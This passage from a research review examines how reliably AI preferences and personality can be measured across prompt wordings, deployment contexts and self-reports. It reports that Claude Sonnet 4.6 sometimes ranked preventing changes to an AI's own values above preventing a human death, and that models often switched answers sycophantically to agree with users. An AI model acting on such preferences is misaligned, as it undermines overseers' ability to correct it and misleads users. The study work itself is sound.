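Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, challenged the result in another way. They had GPT-4o compare lives in the same 11 countries on two rating scales. The four-point scale required the model to lean toward one country, while the five-point scale added a middle option, "No preference". On the four-point scale, GPT-4o favored some countries over others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On the five-point scale, it chose "No preference" in every comparison.

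Khan and colleagues conclude that such answers result largely from how the tester asks. They averaged ratings instead of fitting exchange rates, so their test isn't an exact replication. The forced choices are still meaningful, because GPT-4o seems to have one tendency when it has to choose and another, almost perfectly stable, when it can decline. Averaging over the two scales would show a national bias about half as strong as the forced one, a level GPT-4o displayed on neither scale. Someone whose software must send a single ambulance needs to know about the forced choice, while someone building a chatbot may care more about whether the model declines.

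### Formats that shift the answer

Khan and colleagues also gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, always at temperature 0. They reversed the answer scale or asked for the full text of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's average answer by more than .114, the standard deviation between countries in people's answers. That figure helps gauge the size of the shifts, but it reflects differences between countries, not how much format changes people's answers. Comparing the models with human inconsistency would require data from people who had answered in both formats.

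In a second experiment, GPT-4o rewrote cover letters for technology jobs to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, and the five models judged 600 pairs of these letters. The effect of a format change depended heavily on what changed:

| Change | Smallest effect among six values | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two letters or rating each separately | .025 | .168 |
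| Giving reasons before the rating or only the rating | .015 | .770 |
| Scale with four, five or six points | .031 | .088 |
| Acting as hiring manager, applicant or career coach | .064 | .367 |

The first two rows use one measure of effect size and the last two another, so only rows within each pair are comparable. In both pairs, the larger effects came from the change that altered the model's task more. Khan and colleagues treat all four changes as ones that shouldn't matter. That is convincing for the number of points on a scale, but less so for the roles, since a career coach and a hiring manager may reasonably look for different things in a letter.

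The models in these two papers are now about two years old, and neither paper separates the effect of ordinary rewording from that of changing the task. Later experiments separate the two effects better.

### Fifty wordings of one question

Blumer and colleagues, whose baby-name experiment opened this discussion, used numbers and fictional cities as well as names. For each kind of item they drew up 200 pairs and asked about every pair in both orders under all 50 wordings, which makes 20,000 comparisons per model. The table shows how often an item with a given feature beat one without it, or with less of it, across all the wordings:

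| Feature | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 Mini | Qwen 3.5 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher number | .70 | .78 | .79 | .76 | .72 |
| Name more common in 2020 | .72 | .75 | .65 | .67 | .75 |
| Name more common in 1960 | .40 | .34 | .42 | .34 | .37 |
| Name starting with a vowel | .76 | .74 | .60 | .74 | .75 |
| Name listed first | .52 | .51 | .82 | .51 | .57 |

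All five models leaned toward higher numbers and newer names. Most also favored names that start with a vowel, though Haiku's .60 could be chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had invented the fictional cities, favored some groups of them under essentially every wording. It favored names from mythology and disfavored those based on medieval trades, such as Cooper's Barrel.

The wording still mattered. Blumer and colleagues tested 21 tendencies in Gemini 2.5 Flash, calculating a separate rate for each of the 50 wordings, and for every tendency the rates varied more than chance would explain. Some wordings strengthened a tendency, others suppressed it, and a few reversed it.

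These effects were partly systematic. Wordings that favored the first-listed name tended to favor the first-listed city too. Commands such as "Please indicate which of these two names you lean towards" favored the first option more than other sentence types did. Questions with decisive or judgmental verbs, such as "opt for" or "endorse", produced stronger leanings than questions about feelings or taste.

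The same paraphrase has a similar effect each time, so a paraphrase is more like a situation than a coin toss. Averaging over paraphrases cancels their effects to the extent that those effects go in different directions. It can't remove an effect they all share, and these 50 may share one because one model generated them all from a single question.

Blumer and colleagues split the variance by source for each model and kind of item. Wording accounted for 1 to 20 percent of the variance, and leftover noise for 51 to 92 percent. In Gemini 3 Flash, the effect of wording on numbers and names was too small to distinguish from noise. Extra calls with the same wordings reduce the noise but not the effect of wording.

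Blumer and colleagues also provide a direct test of Epstein's principle. Using an earlier set of comparisons that covered every pair of items, they looked for the ranking that contradicted the fewest of a model's choices. Under single wordings, the best ranking of names contradicted 10 to 28 percent of the choices, excluding one wording that produced almost perfect alphabetical order. When a vote across all 50 wordings decided each comparison, the figure fell to 7 percent, so combining the answers produced more consistent preferences than any single wording except the alphabetical one.

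The vote did less well with numbers, leaving 17 percent of the choices contradicting the best ranking. The figure was about a third for "Which of the two numbers do you personally fancy?" and only 0.2 percent for "which one would you put first?", because the model treats the latter as a request to sort the numbers. A tester who kept the wording with the most consistent answers would therefore have measured the model's ability to sort numbers instead of its preferences.

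### How quickly do repeated answers settle?

Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, measured how many times a tester needs to repeat a prompt. They gave models a traveler's age, education and departure airport, and asked for the probability that the traveler would choose each of 300 US airports. The models were predicting other people's choices and stating the probabilities directly, so the results show how stable such answers are, not what the models themselves prefer.

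The most likely destinations settled within a few answers. When Huang and colleagues compared pairs of answers to the same prompt, the two lists of the five most likely destinations had an average overlap of .72, where 1 means identical lists. Unlikely destinations took more answers to settle. For a traveler leaving Indianapolis, Llama-3.3-70B gave some probability to 19 destinations in its first answer and to 32 across 20 answers. For a much smaller Llama model, the count rose from 29 to 100.

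If a model chooses an option 1 percent of the time, that option has only an 18 percent chance of appearing in 20 samples. Twenty samples can therefore be enough to identify a model's usual choice while missing a rare one that could do harm.

Even when one model gives stable answers, another may give different ones. The Llama models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters were each fairly consistent, but their top-five lists had an average overlap of only .12. Paraphrasing the prompt changed the summary measures by only about 10 percent. Changing the traveler's age had a much larger effect, about as large as the difference between those two models. But a 20-year-old and a 70-year-old may well want to fly to different places, so a model that changed its answer with the traveler's age was following the prompt.

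### Five deployment contexts

Trhlik and colleagues gave five models the same choices within different tasks. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model chose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and also when asked the bare question, which the researchers call neutral. The models could reason for up to 768 tokens (short pieces of text) before choosing. The overall patterns were similar when the researchers repeated both experiments without the reasoning.

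The first experiment followed up an audit of GPT-4o-mini that had found consistent favoritism toward countries in the Global North. The models compared 15 countries on four subjective questions, such as which has "better vibes", and two factual ones, about democracy and life expectancy. Each pair appeared in both orders 20 times per context. The second experiment repeated the utility fitting of Mazeika and colleagues on 50 outcomes. Together, the experiments produced more than 1.2 million choices.

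For every question about countries, the researchers took two contexts at a time and tested whether they led to different winners. They used only decisions that stayed the same when the options changed places, about 80 percent of the total. On Llama-3.3-70B they ran the same test for paraphrases and for changes of temperature:

| What changed | Comparisons with a significant shift | Share |
|---|---|---|
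| Deployment context | 22 of 60 | 37% |
| Paraphrase | 3 of 30 | 10% |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 | 5% |

At the usual threshold for significance, about 5 percent of comparisons will look like shifts even when nothing has changed. The result for temperature is what we would expect if temperature had no effect. The result for paraphrases could easily be chance as well, since three or more false alarms in 30 independent tests would occur about one time in five. Changes in context produced 22 shifts in 60 tests, where we would expect three false alarms.

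Context also produced detectable shifts in 37 percent of comparisons across all five models, from 15 of 60 for Llama-3.1-8B to 33 of 60 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These counts are a poor guide to the size of the shifts. The gap between the average ranks of northern and southern countries moved by 1.9 places out of 15 from one context to another on matters of taste, and by 0.4 on matters of fact.

Context shifted the answers in 31 percent of comparisons on matters of fact, not far below the 40 percent for matters of taste. Facts such as a country's life expectancy don't change when the context is a Reddit post, so the model must have made mistakes in at least one of the two contexts. Some of the shifts on matters of taste may have the same cause, such as less careful reasoning in informal writing, and have little to do with preferences.

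### A correlation of .96 and a changed ranking

In the utility experiment, the rankings of the 50 outcomes correlated at .96 on average between contexts. Yet 60.8 percent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. Each outcome had ten chances to do so, because five contexts make ten pairs. On average, 21.9 percent of outcomes changed rank significantly between a given pair of contexts.

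Both results can be true, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the utilities of all the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, and each context shifts every utility by an independent amount with a standard deviation of .2. The utilities in two contexts then correlate at 1/(1 + .04), or .96. For a group of similar outcomes whose utilities have a standard deviation of only .3, the same shifts give a correlation of .09/(.09 + .04), or .69. A small shift can reorder outcomes that were nearly tied, even though almost any context will leave nuclear war below a gift of money.

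The outcomes about human life involved preventing a death or adding a year of life in seven regions of the world. Rankings of these outcomes from different contexts correlated at .88 on average, but Qwen's two least similar contexts correlated at only .42. Across models and contexts, rank changed significantly in 24 percent of the comparisons for human life and 34 percent of those for animals, compared with 7 percent for world events such as mass extinction.

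Trhlik and colleagues explain the difference by saying that context matters most where a judgment has little objective basis. Close utilities may also explain part of it, since world events are much further apart in value than deaths in different regions are. Either way, the difference limits what the robustness checks of Mazeika and colleagues can show. A high correlation over 500 very different outcomes is compatible with large changes among similar ones, and their claims about the lives of different nationalities depend on comparisons between similar outcomes.

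Exchange rates between outcomes also varied with context. Trhlik and colleagues calculated these rates by setting the utility of "no change" to zero and dividing one outcome's utility by another's. For each pair of outcomes, they then divided the largest of the ratios from the five contexts by the smallest. The median result was 2.47, so a model that valued one outcome twice as much as a second in one context might value it almost five times as much in a different context. This figure is large because it compares the two most extreme contexts. The typical difference between two contexts was a factor of 1.55.

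Ratios are also unstable when the denominator is near zero. If an outcome's utility goes from .1 to .2, every ratio that divides by it is halved, though the model's preferences have hardly changed. This probably explains much of the extreme movement, with a tenth of the pairs shifting by a factor of about 22 or more. The problem is smaller when the denominator is the utility of a large sum of money, but the price of a human life still moved by a median factor of 1.89. Trhlik and colleagues tested paraphrases and temperature on the country questions but not on the utilities, so it isn't clear how much of this movement ordinary rewording would have produced.

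Context also changed the order in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked outcomes. For six of the seven regions, it ranked preventing changes to an AI's own values above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did this for two regions when writing the video script and for none in the other three contexts. A safety researcher who asked only the bare question would have missed this ranking.

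### Why the neutral prompt is not an average

Trhlik and colleagues found that a neutral prompt, which asks the bare question without a task, moved the country rankings toward the Global North in all five models, compared with each model's own average over the five contexts. Asking only the bare question therefore gives a biased estimate of that average, and the result is not a baseline that the other contexts scatter around.

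The utilities point the same way. A prompt in the middle of the others would usually be closer to each of them than they are to one another. These are the average numbers of places, out of 50, by which an outcome's rank differed between two contexts:

| | News | School | Video | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| News | | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| School | | | 1.9 | 2.8 |
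| Video | | | | 2.9 |

The news article, school essay and video script are closer to one another than to the neutral prompt. Reddit is the most unusual context and the neutral prompt is the second most unusual, and these two are further apart than any other pair. The audit of GPT-4o-mini and the work of Mazeika and colleagues both relied on bare questions, so their results describe one rather distinctive context.

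This may be because a model given two options and no explanation responds as if it were taking a test. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether context changes what a model prefers or only its guess about what the user expects.

### Stories, roles and conversations

The software logs that Mazeika and colleagues placed before their questions made little difference, but Shaw and colleagues found that emotional text had a larger effect. They collected 60 distractors, half of them short stories and half images, with equal numbers of pleasant, neutral and unpleasant ones. They placed these before moral questions put to three small models and GPT-4.1.

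Unpleasant stories generally made the models less likely to follow moral rules and more likely to condemn other people. The drop of more than 30 percent mentioned earlier came from Llama-3.2-3B and compares unpleasant stories with no story. The largest drop in any model relative to neutral stories, for the same clear-cut cases, was a little over 10 percent. Most of the effect on Llama therefore came from adding a story of any mood, and pleasant stories also made that model less moral. Images had effects of less than 2 percentage points.

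Averaging over pleasant and unpleasant stories would cancel some of the effect of mood, but the effect of having any story would remain. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant details did not reliably remove the influence, and it made two of them more sensitive. Letting the models reason first reduced the influence but did not eliminate it. In one case, Qwen reasoned that a person who had just dealt with an untidy roommate might be in a bad mood, then considered what that person was likely to do. It had partly turned a question about what to choose into a prediction about a character, which made the story relevant to its answer.

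GPT-4.1 was mostly unaffected on two of the three sets of moral questions. This suggests that stronger models may be better at ignoring such stories, but within two families of small models, the larger versions were sometimes more sensitive to them.

Roles and conversation partners also affect how a model behaves. Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, gave a language model short personality descriptions, such as "energetic, sociable, talkative", and had it talk to a second model that had none. The conversations were friendly small talk, a dispute over a refund, a joint decision about which artworks to save from a fire, and comforting someone upset. Another language model then rated the personality expressed. High and low versions of a trait were easier to tell apart in small talk and the joint decision than in the dispute and the comforting conversation.

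The outcomes changed as well. In the joint decision, highly extraverted agents reached agreement 80 percent of the time and introverted agents 40 percent. In the refund dispute the order reversed, with extraverts reaching agreement 10 percent of the time and introverts 20 percent. All the rates are multiples of 10 percent, which suggests that each condition had only a few conversations, so the reversal may be due to chance.

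Han and colleagues interpret their results through Fleeson's Whole Trait Theory, arguing that the models were adapting to each conversation rather than behaving inconsistently. The changes make sense, since a refund dispute leaves less room for charm. But the averages for each setting would also look sensible if every persona had shifted in the same way. The researchers also assigned the personalities, so the study shows how a model plays a character in different settings but can't show how stable the model's own preferences are.

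Developers have begun to run similar checks. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview included pairwise tests of the model's preferences. According to Trhlik and colleagues, those preferences shifted substantially depending on who asked and how. They add that the test covered a single model family and a narrow scenario about the model's welfare.

### Noise and pattern

Some of this variation averages out, like the error Epstein described. Averaging over calls removes the effect of the random draw behind each answer, and presenting the options in both orders cancels a bias toward the label "A" or the first option. Temperature had no detectable effect on the country rankings or the fitted means.

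Paraphrases have intermediate effects. These were hard to tell from chance in Llama-3.3-70B, and usually real but modest in the models that Blumer and colleagues tested. Averaging over a broad set of paraphrases should remove most of this variation, provided they all keep the question's meaning.

The effects of context don't average out in the same sense. They recurred over 20 repetitions, and Trhlik and colleagues ran their paraphrase test within each context, so the effects are unlikely to come from a quirk of one wording. Averaging over contexts hides the differences without removing them, as with Ben and Clara. The same is true of the effects of offering a "No preference" option and of asking for reasons first.

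This resembles the if-then profiles of the children at Mischel and Shoda's summer camp, but the camp researchers removed each situation's effect on the average child before calculating a child's profile. All five models moved toward the Global South when writing a video script, so that shift reflects the situation more than any one model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave debts so much more weight when writing for Reddit that its rankings of sums of money in two contexts correlated at only .60. No other model's money rankings changed that much, so this looks more like part of a profile. Both kinds of shift affect what Claude will choose, so someone deciding whether to use it for a particular task needs to know about both.

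More capable models' preferences may also vary more with context. Of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and Llama-3.1-8B the least. Mazeika and colleagues found that choices became more coherent as models improved, but the two findings could both be true if stronger models answer more consistently within a task and distinguish more sharply between tasks. However, five models are too few to establish a trend, and an erratic model will show fewer statistically significant shifts because the noise in its answers hides them.

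Trhlik and colleagues have published the models' choices, so other researchers could run the summer-camp test on them. They would split each model's answers into two halves, subtract the five-model average in each context, and check whether the model's profile was similar in both halves. If both halves used identical prompts, the profiles would almost certainly match, because only the random draw would differ. A fairer test would reword each task description in the second half. This would help show whether Claude weighs debts differently whenever the setting is Reddit, or only when the prompt includes one particular sentence about Reddit.

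## Do a model's average scores predict what it does?

Suppose Claude weighed debts differently in Reddit prompts than in others, however the tester worded them. That result would be repeatable, but a repeatable score may predict nothing else. An adult's height barely changes from one month to the next, so two measurements of the same group correlate at nearly 1, but height doesn't predict who will arrive on time. Reliability only sets a maximum for prediction, because a score's correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of its reliability.

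To find out whether a model's scores predict its behavior, researchers have to measure the behavior separately. They usually ask the model to describe itself or to choose between options, then give it a task and check whether the two results correlate. The answer depends heavily on which behavior they measure, for reasons that psychologists worked out in the 1970s.

### The matching rule

Attitude researchers had found the same low correlations that Mischel found for traits. For example, people's attitudes toward religion hardly predicted whether they performed any single religious act, such as praying before a meal. Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen argued that researchers had been comparing measures of different breadth. They argued that a broad attitude should predict an average over many relevant acts, and that researchers should ask about a specific act if they want to predict it. They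 recommended matching the question to the behavior in action, target, context and time.

Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard tested the rule in a study published in 1979. They asked women about their attitudes and then found out whether the women used birth control pills over the next two years:

| Attitude toward | Correlation with using the pill |
|---|---|
| Birth control | .08 |
| Birth control pills | .32 |
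| Using birth control pills | .53 |
| Using birth control pills during the next two years | .57 |

The women and the behavior stayed the same, so the difference came from the questions. A woman who approves of birth control may use another method or want a child, so the .08 doesn't make the broad attitude useless. A broad attitude might still predict an average over many acts, as the dominance questionnaires in Buss and Craik's study did.

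Applied to language models, the rule implies that a personality questionnaire should predict a model's behavior on any single task poorly, but its average behavior over many tasks better. If the questionnaire fails to predict behavior on one task, that is therefore weak evidence against it.

### Stable self-reports and unrelated behavior

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave models two questionnaires designed for people, one measuring the Big Five traits and the other self-regulation (self-control and the pursuit of goals). Each model answered three times under every combination of three system prompts and three temperatures. Six small models with instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, gave significantly steadier answers than their untuned versions on five of the six traits.

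The researchers then tested 12 instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on four kinds of behavior:

- risk-taking, in a game where the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some carry penalties
- implicit bias, measured by how the model pairs the names of social groups with words such as "good" and "bad"
- honesty, measured by whether the model's confidence in its factual answers matches its accuracy and stays the same on review
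- sycophancy, or conforming to other people's opinions, measured by whether the model changes its answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagrees

Only about 24 percent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about 5 percent, so the self-reports probably carried some information about behavior. But only 52 percent of the significant links were in the direction psychologists would expect from people, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance. The largest Qwen model was the only one clearly above chance, with 82 percent of all its links in the expected direction.

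For each model, Han and colleagues checked whether it behaved differently in runs where it described itself differently. This design makes it hard for a stable self-report to predict behavior. If a model rates its agreeableness at 4.2 out of 5 every time, its rating can't correlate with its behavior from run to run, even if it is much more agreeable than other models. Epstein asked about differences between individuals, and comparing runs of one model doesn't answer that question.

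A second experiment avoids this problem by changing the self-reports on purpose. The researchers told the models to act as an agreeable persona, then tried to infer from each run's scores whether it had used that persona. With one of the three versions of the persona prompt, the odds that a run had used the persona rose about 50-fold with each additional standard deviation of self-reported agreeableness, but only 1.03-fold with each additional standard deviation of sycophancy. The figure for sycophancy was at most about 1.4 with any version. A persona of high self-regulation also changed the self-reports but had no significant effect on risk-taking.

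By the matching rule, though, this is still a mismatch, because it compares a broad trait with one narrow act. An agreeable assistant might be kinder and more patient without giving up its view on a moral dilemma. The experiment shows that telling a model to be agreeable won't reliably make it sycophantic, but it didn't test whether the instruction would change an average over many kinds of agreeable behavior.

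### Asking about the behavior itself

Many of the same researchers later tested whether the broad questionnaire was the problem. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models the Big Five questionnaire and a set of narrower questions about the tasks. They based the narrower set on Ajzen's theory of planned behavior, in which an intention to act comes from a person's attitude, the social pressure they feel and their sense of control. For example, they asked each model whether it intended to flip cards carefully in the card game.

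Each set of questions described one of two policies. In the card game these were avoiding losses and seeking gains, and in the sycophancy task they were judging independently and deferring when uncertain. Every model answered about both policies under 27 combinations of settings. In some runs the task followed the questions in the same conversation. In others it came in a separate conversation, where the model couldn't see its earlier answers. The table shows how self-reports correlated with behavior, using the model's attitude toward the policy for honesty and its intention to follow the policy for the other three tasks:

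| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 |
| Card game | .22 | .12 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 |

Kocielnik and colleagues treat honesty, sycophancy and the card game as behavior under voluntary control. Across these three tasks, the narrow self-reports correlated with behavior at .40 on average when both came from the same conversation. This is comparable to the correlation of about .47 between people's intentions and their behavior. The best Big Five trait for each task correlated with behavior at only .06 or .07.

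When the models played personas, their Big Five scores predicted nothing from one run to the next. Poor reliability doesn't explain this failure, because the models' answers to different questions about the same trait agreed about as closely as people's do, with average reliabilities from .79 to .86.

### Why did sycophancy collapse?

Kocielnik and colleagues propose two reasons why a model's self-reports and behavior can agree. Training may have shaped both, in which case they should still agree when tested in separate conversations. Or the self-report questions may influence the behavior that follows because they are still in the model's input. The researchers call this priming, and it disappears when the task moves to a new conversation.

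The sycophancy results show how strong priming can be. Without a questionnaire, the models changed their answers to agree with the user 55 percent of the time. They did so 43 percent of the time after questions about deferring, and almost never after questions about independent judgment. Even the Big Five questionnaire, which doesn't mention deferring, lowered the rate to 17 percent. A tester who gives the questionnaire first may therefore conclude that a model resists pressure when it resists only because of the questionnaire. The researchers recommend separate conversations for any test meant to predict how a model will behave in use.

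The correlation for honesty persisted in separate conversations, but mostly in a few models. Three of the 11 had correlations between .86 and .97, while seven were at .15 or below. The average of .53 is therefore a poor guide to what any particular model will do. Across all the tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B still had a clearly positive correlation.

The scoring method also affects how much the correlations mean. The researchers scored each run by how closely the behavior followed the policy in its questions. A model that endorses independence more than deference, and also acts more independently, will produce one cluster of runs that score high on both measures and another cluster that score low on both. If the clusters are two standard deviations apart on each measure, the correlation over all the runs is .50 even when the measures are unrelated within each cluster.

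The plots for honesty, sycophancy and implicit bias show this two-cluster pattern. The card game was the only case where self-reports and behavior also rose together among runs with the same policy. The narrow questions may therefore predict which of two policies a model will lean toward, but not how strongly it will do so in a given run. The Big Five questions described no policy, so a gap between two clusters couldn't improve their results. This difference in scoring probably explains some of the narrow questions' advantage.

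The scoring may also explain the strange result for implicit bias, where models that endorsed a policy more strongly followed it less. This explanation is simpler than Kocielnik and colleagues' comparison to people whose efforts to suppress a bias make it worse. If a model endorses unbiased sorting much more than fast, intuitive sorting, and then sorts in the same stereotyped way after both sets of questions, the policy it endorses more will always be the one it follows less. When the researchers compared matched runs by their raw bias scores, the strong negative correlation disappeared.

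### The missing experiment

The success of the narrow questions fits what the matching rule predicts for single acts. Under the same rule, a broad score should predict behavior averaged over many different tasks, which is also Epstein's principle, but neither study tested this.

Kocielnik and colleagues came closest to testing this in an additional analysis that averaged each model's scores over all its runs and compared the 11 models. Models that rated themselves as more neurotic took fewer risks in the card game, as psychologists would expect. But models that rated themselves as more open showed more implicit bias, the opposite of what psychologists would expect. With only 11 models, a correlation has to reach about .60 to be statistically significant, so the analysis could easily have missed real links. Each average also covered many runs of a single task, so it doesn't show how a model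 behaves across different tasks.

The missing experiment would use a questionnaire to measure a broad trait in many models and then observe each model in many tasks that call for that trait. For agreeableness, the tasks might include dividing a reward with another agent and replying to an insult. The researchers would use several wordings of the questionnaire and give it in a separate conversation from the tasks.

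Suppose questionnaire scores correlate at .15 with behavior on a typical task, and behavior on any two tasks correlates at .10. An average over 20 tasks would then have a reliability of .69 and should correlate with the questionnaire scores at .15 × √(.69/.10), or about .39. A study would need roughly 50 models to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of that size, and more if many came from the same family and behaved alike.

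A correlation near zero with the 20-task average would be much stronger evidence against the questionnaire than a failure to predict behavior on any single task. But the researchers should first check whether models' behavior on one task correlates with their behavior on the others. If models that share generously are no more likely than others to answer insults politely, there is no general agreeableness in their behavior for a questionnaire to predict.

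### Choices with a cost

In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) compared what models say they like with what they choose when the choice has consequences. They first asked each of three Claude models 300 times what it would like to talk about, then built a virtual environment with four rooms of letters for the model to read and answer. One room had letters on the model's favorite topics, and the others had coding problems, repetitive tasks or harsh criticism of the model.

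When the models could explore freely, Claude Opus 4 chose 42 percent of its letters from the favorite room, Claude Sonnet 4 chose 55 percent, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose 26 percent. Random choice would have given 25 percent. Stated preferences therefore predicted reading choices in two of the three models. The statements and the choices both concerned topics of conversation, so they match fairly closely in Fishbein and Ajzen's sense.

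The researchers then made the favorite room ten times as expensive to enter as the room of criticism. Opus 4's share fell only to 36 percent, while Sonnet 4's fell to 28 percent. In another condition, entering the room of criticism paid ten times as much as entering the favorite room. Opus 4 still read slightly more favorite letters (3.6 per session) than critical ones (3.3). Sonnet 4 read 2.5 favorite letters and 4.6 critical ones per session, and Sonnet 3.7 spent much of its time going in and out of the highest-paying room to collect coins.

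These results are hard to interpret as prices because nobody told the models what the coins were for, and the coins depended on entering a room rather than reading the letters there. Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had run out of money when it had plenty. Each figure comes from only ten sessions, and the alternatives to letters on a model's favorite topics included chores and insults. A fifth room, with letters on another model's favorite topics, would have shown whether a model's own stated interests mattered or whether it would read anything interesting.

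Tagliabue and Dung had less success with a well-being questionnaire scored from 42 to 294. Opus 4 averaged 178 over 20 repetitions, with a standard deviation below 5. When they also asked it to put its answers in a code block, the average rose to 204. Repeating only the original prompt would have made the score look more stable than it was.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made their measure more like actual behavior by requiring 20 models to perform the tasks they chose. The models tended to prefer technical work over real estate, and explaining concepts over giving relationship advice. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences, so results from older models may understate how well current models' choices can be predicted. If a company lets an AI agent pick its own assignments, this kind of test should predict its choices better than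 a personality questionnaire, though it doesn't show how well the agent would do the assignments it tends to avoid.

### Do models work harder for outcomes they prefer?

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether a model's preferences between outcomes affect the quality of its work. They used Mazeika and colleagues' method to fit utilities for seven models, with outcomes such as saving the lives of people of a given religion or nationality. The utilities correctly predicted 94 percent of the choices left out of the fitting.

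The same models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts into English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. Every piece of work had two versions of the prompt, one with an outcome the model had ranked high and one with an outcome it had ranked low. Three other models judged which of the two results was better without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

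| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urged to do well or not | 76.8% |
| Called "world-class" or "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause or no sponsor | 40.5% |

Over 8,400 pairs of prompts, the models did not do detectably better work for outcomes they had ranked high. The other comparisons show that they could have done better work and that the judges would have noticed. The last comparison also shows that a sponsor's cause could affect their work when the cause was harmful, although Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that models had probably learned in training to avoid.

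The null result isn't surprising under the matching rule. The utilities came from models' statements about which outcome is better, while the test measured how well a model writes when a better outcome depends on its writing. A translator may care a great deal about which charity gets a donation and still translate equally well for both. But the null result does undermine the inference that a model with a coherent ranking has a goal that shapes everything it does. A commenter on *do llms have desires*, a forum post about the study, conceded that it is hard to make an essay task realistic while also telling the model that lives depend on it.

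The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, found a similar split. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured how much models favored different entities, then looked for effects on the models' behavior. As Zhou and Ackerman summarize the results, the preferences showed up in the models' donation advice and in what they refused to do, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Giving donation advice is much closer to stating a preference than performing a task well is.

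Effort can vary in duration as well as quality. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when a long task led to a donation, how long models kept working depended on who would receive the money. A ranking of outcomes might therefore help predict when a model gives up, even if it doesn't help predict how well the model writes.

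## Does a stable average show that a preference lies behind it?

A researcher asks a model 1,000 times, each time in a new conversation, whether it would rather take a train or a plane. It picks the train 70 percent of the time, and 71 percent when the researcher repeats the test a week later. The two figures were almost certain to agree, so their agreement doesn't show that the model has a stable preference. If the model's weights, the settings and the population of prompts stay the same, every answer is an independent draw from one fixed distribution, and the average of enough draws will settle near that distribution's mean.

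A model that chose between two options at random would pass the same test. Over 1,000 prompts, the rate at which it chose one option would have a standard error of √(.25/1,000), or 1.6 percentage points, so two such rates would fall within 4.4 points of each other 95 percent of the time. With 10,000 prompts in each test, they would fall within 1.4 points equally often. Adding prompts brings the two averages closer together for any model, whether or not it has a preference.

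Setting the temperature to zero makes the test even easier to pass. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models' taste in films, counted repeatability at temperature zero as part of its evidence that the preferences were valid. All eight models passed, and three gave perfectly consistent answers over 400 calls, but a program that always answered "A" would also have been perfectly consistent.

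The film study also included a harder check, in which the question itself changed. In the four largest models, rankings from different wordings of a question about which film was preferable correlated at .84 to .88 on average. The researchers also asked for a film to recommend to a general audience, which they reasonably treat as a different task, and those rankings correlated with the others at only about .3. The high correlations between wordings are informative because they could also have been low.

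Fleeson's correlation of about .9 between people's weekly averages is also better evidence than a model's agreement with itself. People can change from one week to the next, for example if they fall ill or quarrel with a friend, while a model's weights stay fixed unless someone retrains or replaces it. The correlation also depends on how people rank relative to one another. If all of Fleeson's participants had decided how to act by flipping a fair coin, their averages would have been near the middle of the scale, and the correlation between weeks would have been about zero.

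### Ranking models instead

Comparing several models, as Fleeson compared people, rules out pure chance but little else. Suppose the models' true rates of choosing the train have a standard deviation of one percentage point, so that nearly all are between 48 and 52 percent. The variance of the rates is .0001 and the variance of a single choice is about .25, so single choices correlate at only .0004. That is far below the .05 in the earlier example, yet averages over about 22,500 prompts would have a reliability of .90. Trhlik and colleagues collected more than 1.2 million choices, so a test of this size is practical.

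The difference between the models could be trivial. If some lean very slightly toward whichever option is labeled "A", and the researcher always labels the train "A", the models will keep their ranks from one test to the next.

*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) uses reliability more modestly. It draws on 345,667 records of AI agents at work, covering 80 models and 21 benchmarks, and keeps only traits that reliably distinguished one model from another. This is a sensible way to choose traits for describing how agents differ, but it can't show what causes the differences. The paper does also link one trait to task success, since agents that planned more tended to succeed more often.

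### Tests that a model could fail

We learn more from an average if we compare it with a result that could contradict it, such as answers to a different kind of prompt. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* had models judge, in dollars, how good it would be to buy an item at a listed price. If a model values a mug at one fixed amount, raising the price by two dollars should make the offer exactly two dollars worse. The paper concludes that the averages of many judgments don't fit any set of fixed values. Collecting more answers can't fix this, because averaging has already removed most of the noise.

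An average may also combine several preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that assuming several hidden rankings predicts a model's choices better than assuming one. Suppose that, on each call, a model uses one of these three rankings of vacations, with equal probability:

- beach, city, mountains
- city, mountains, beach
- mountains, beach, city

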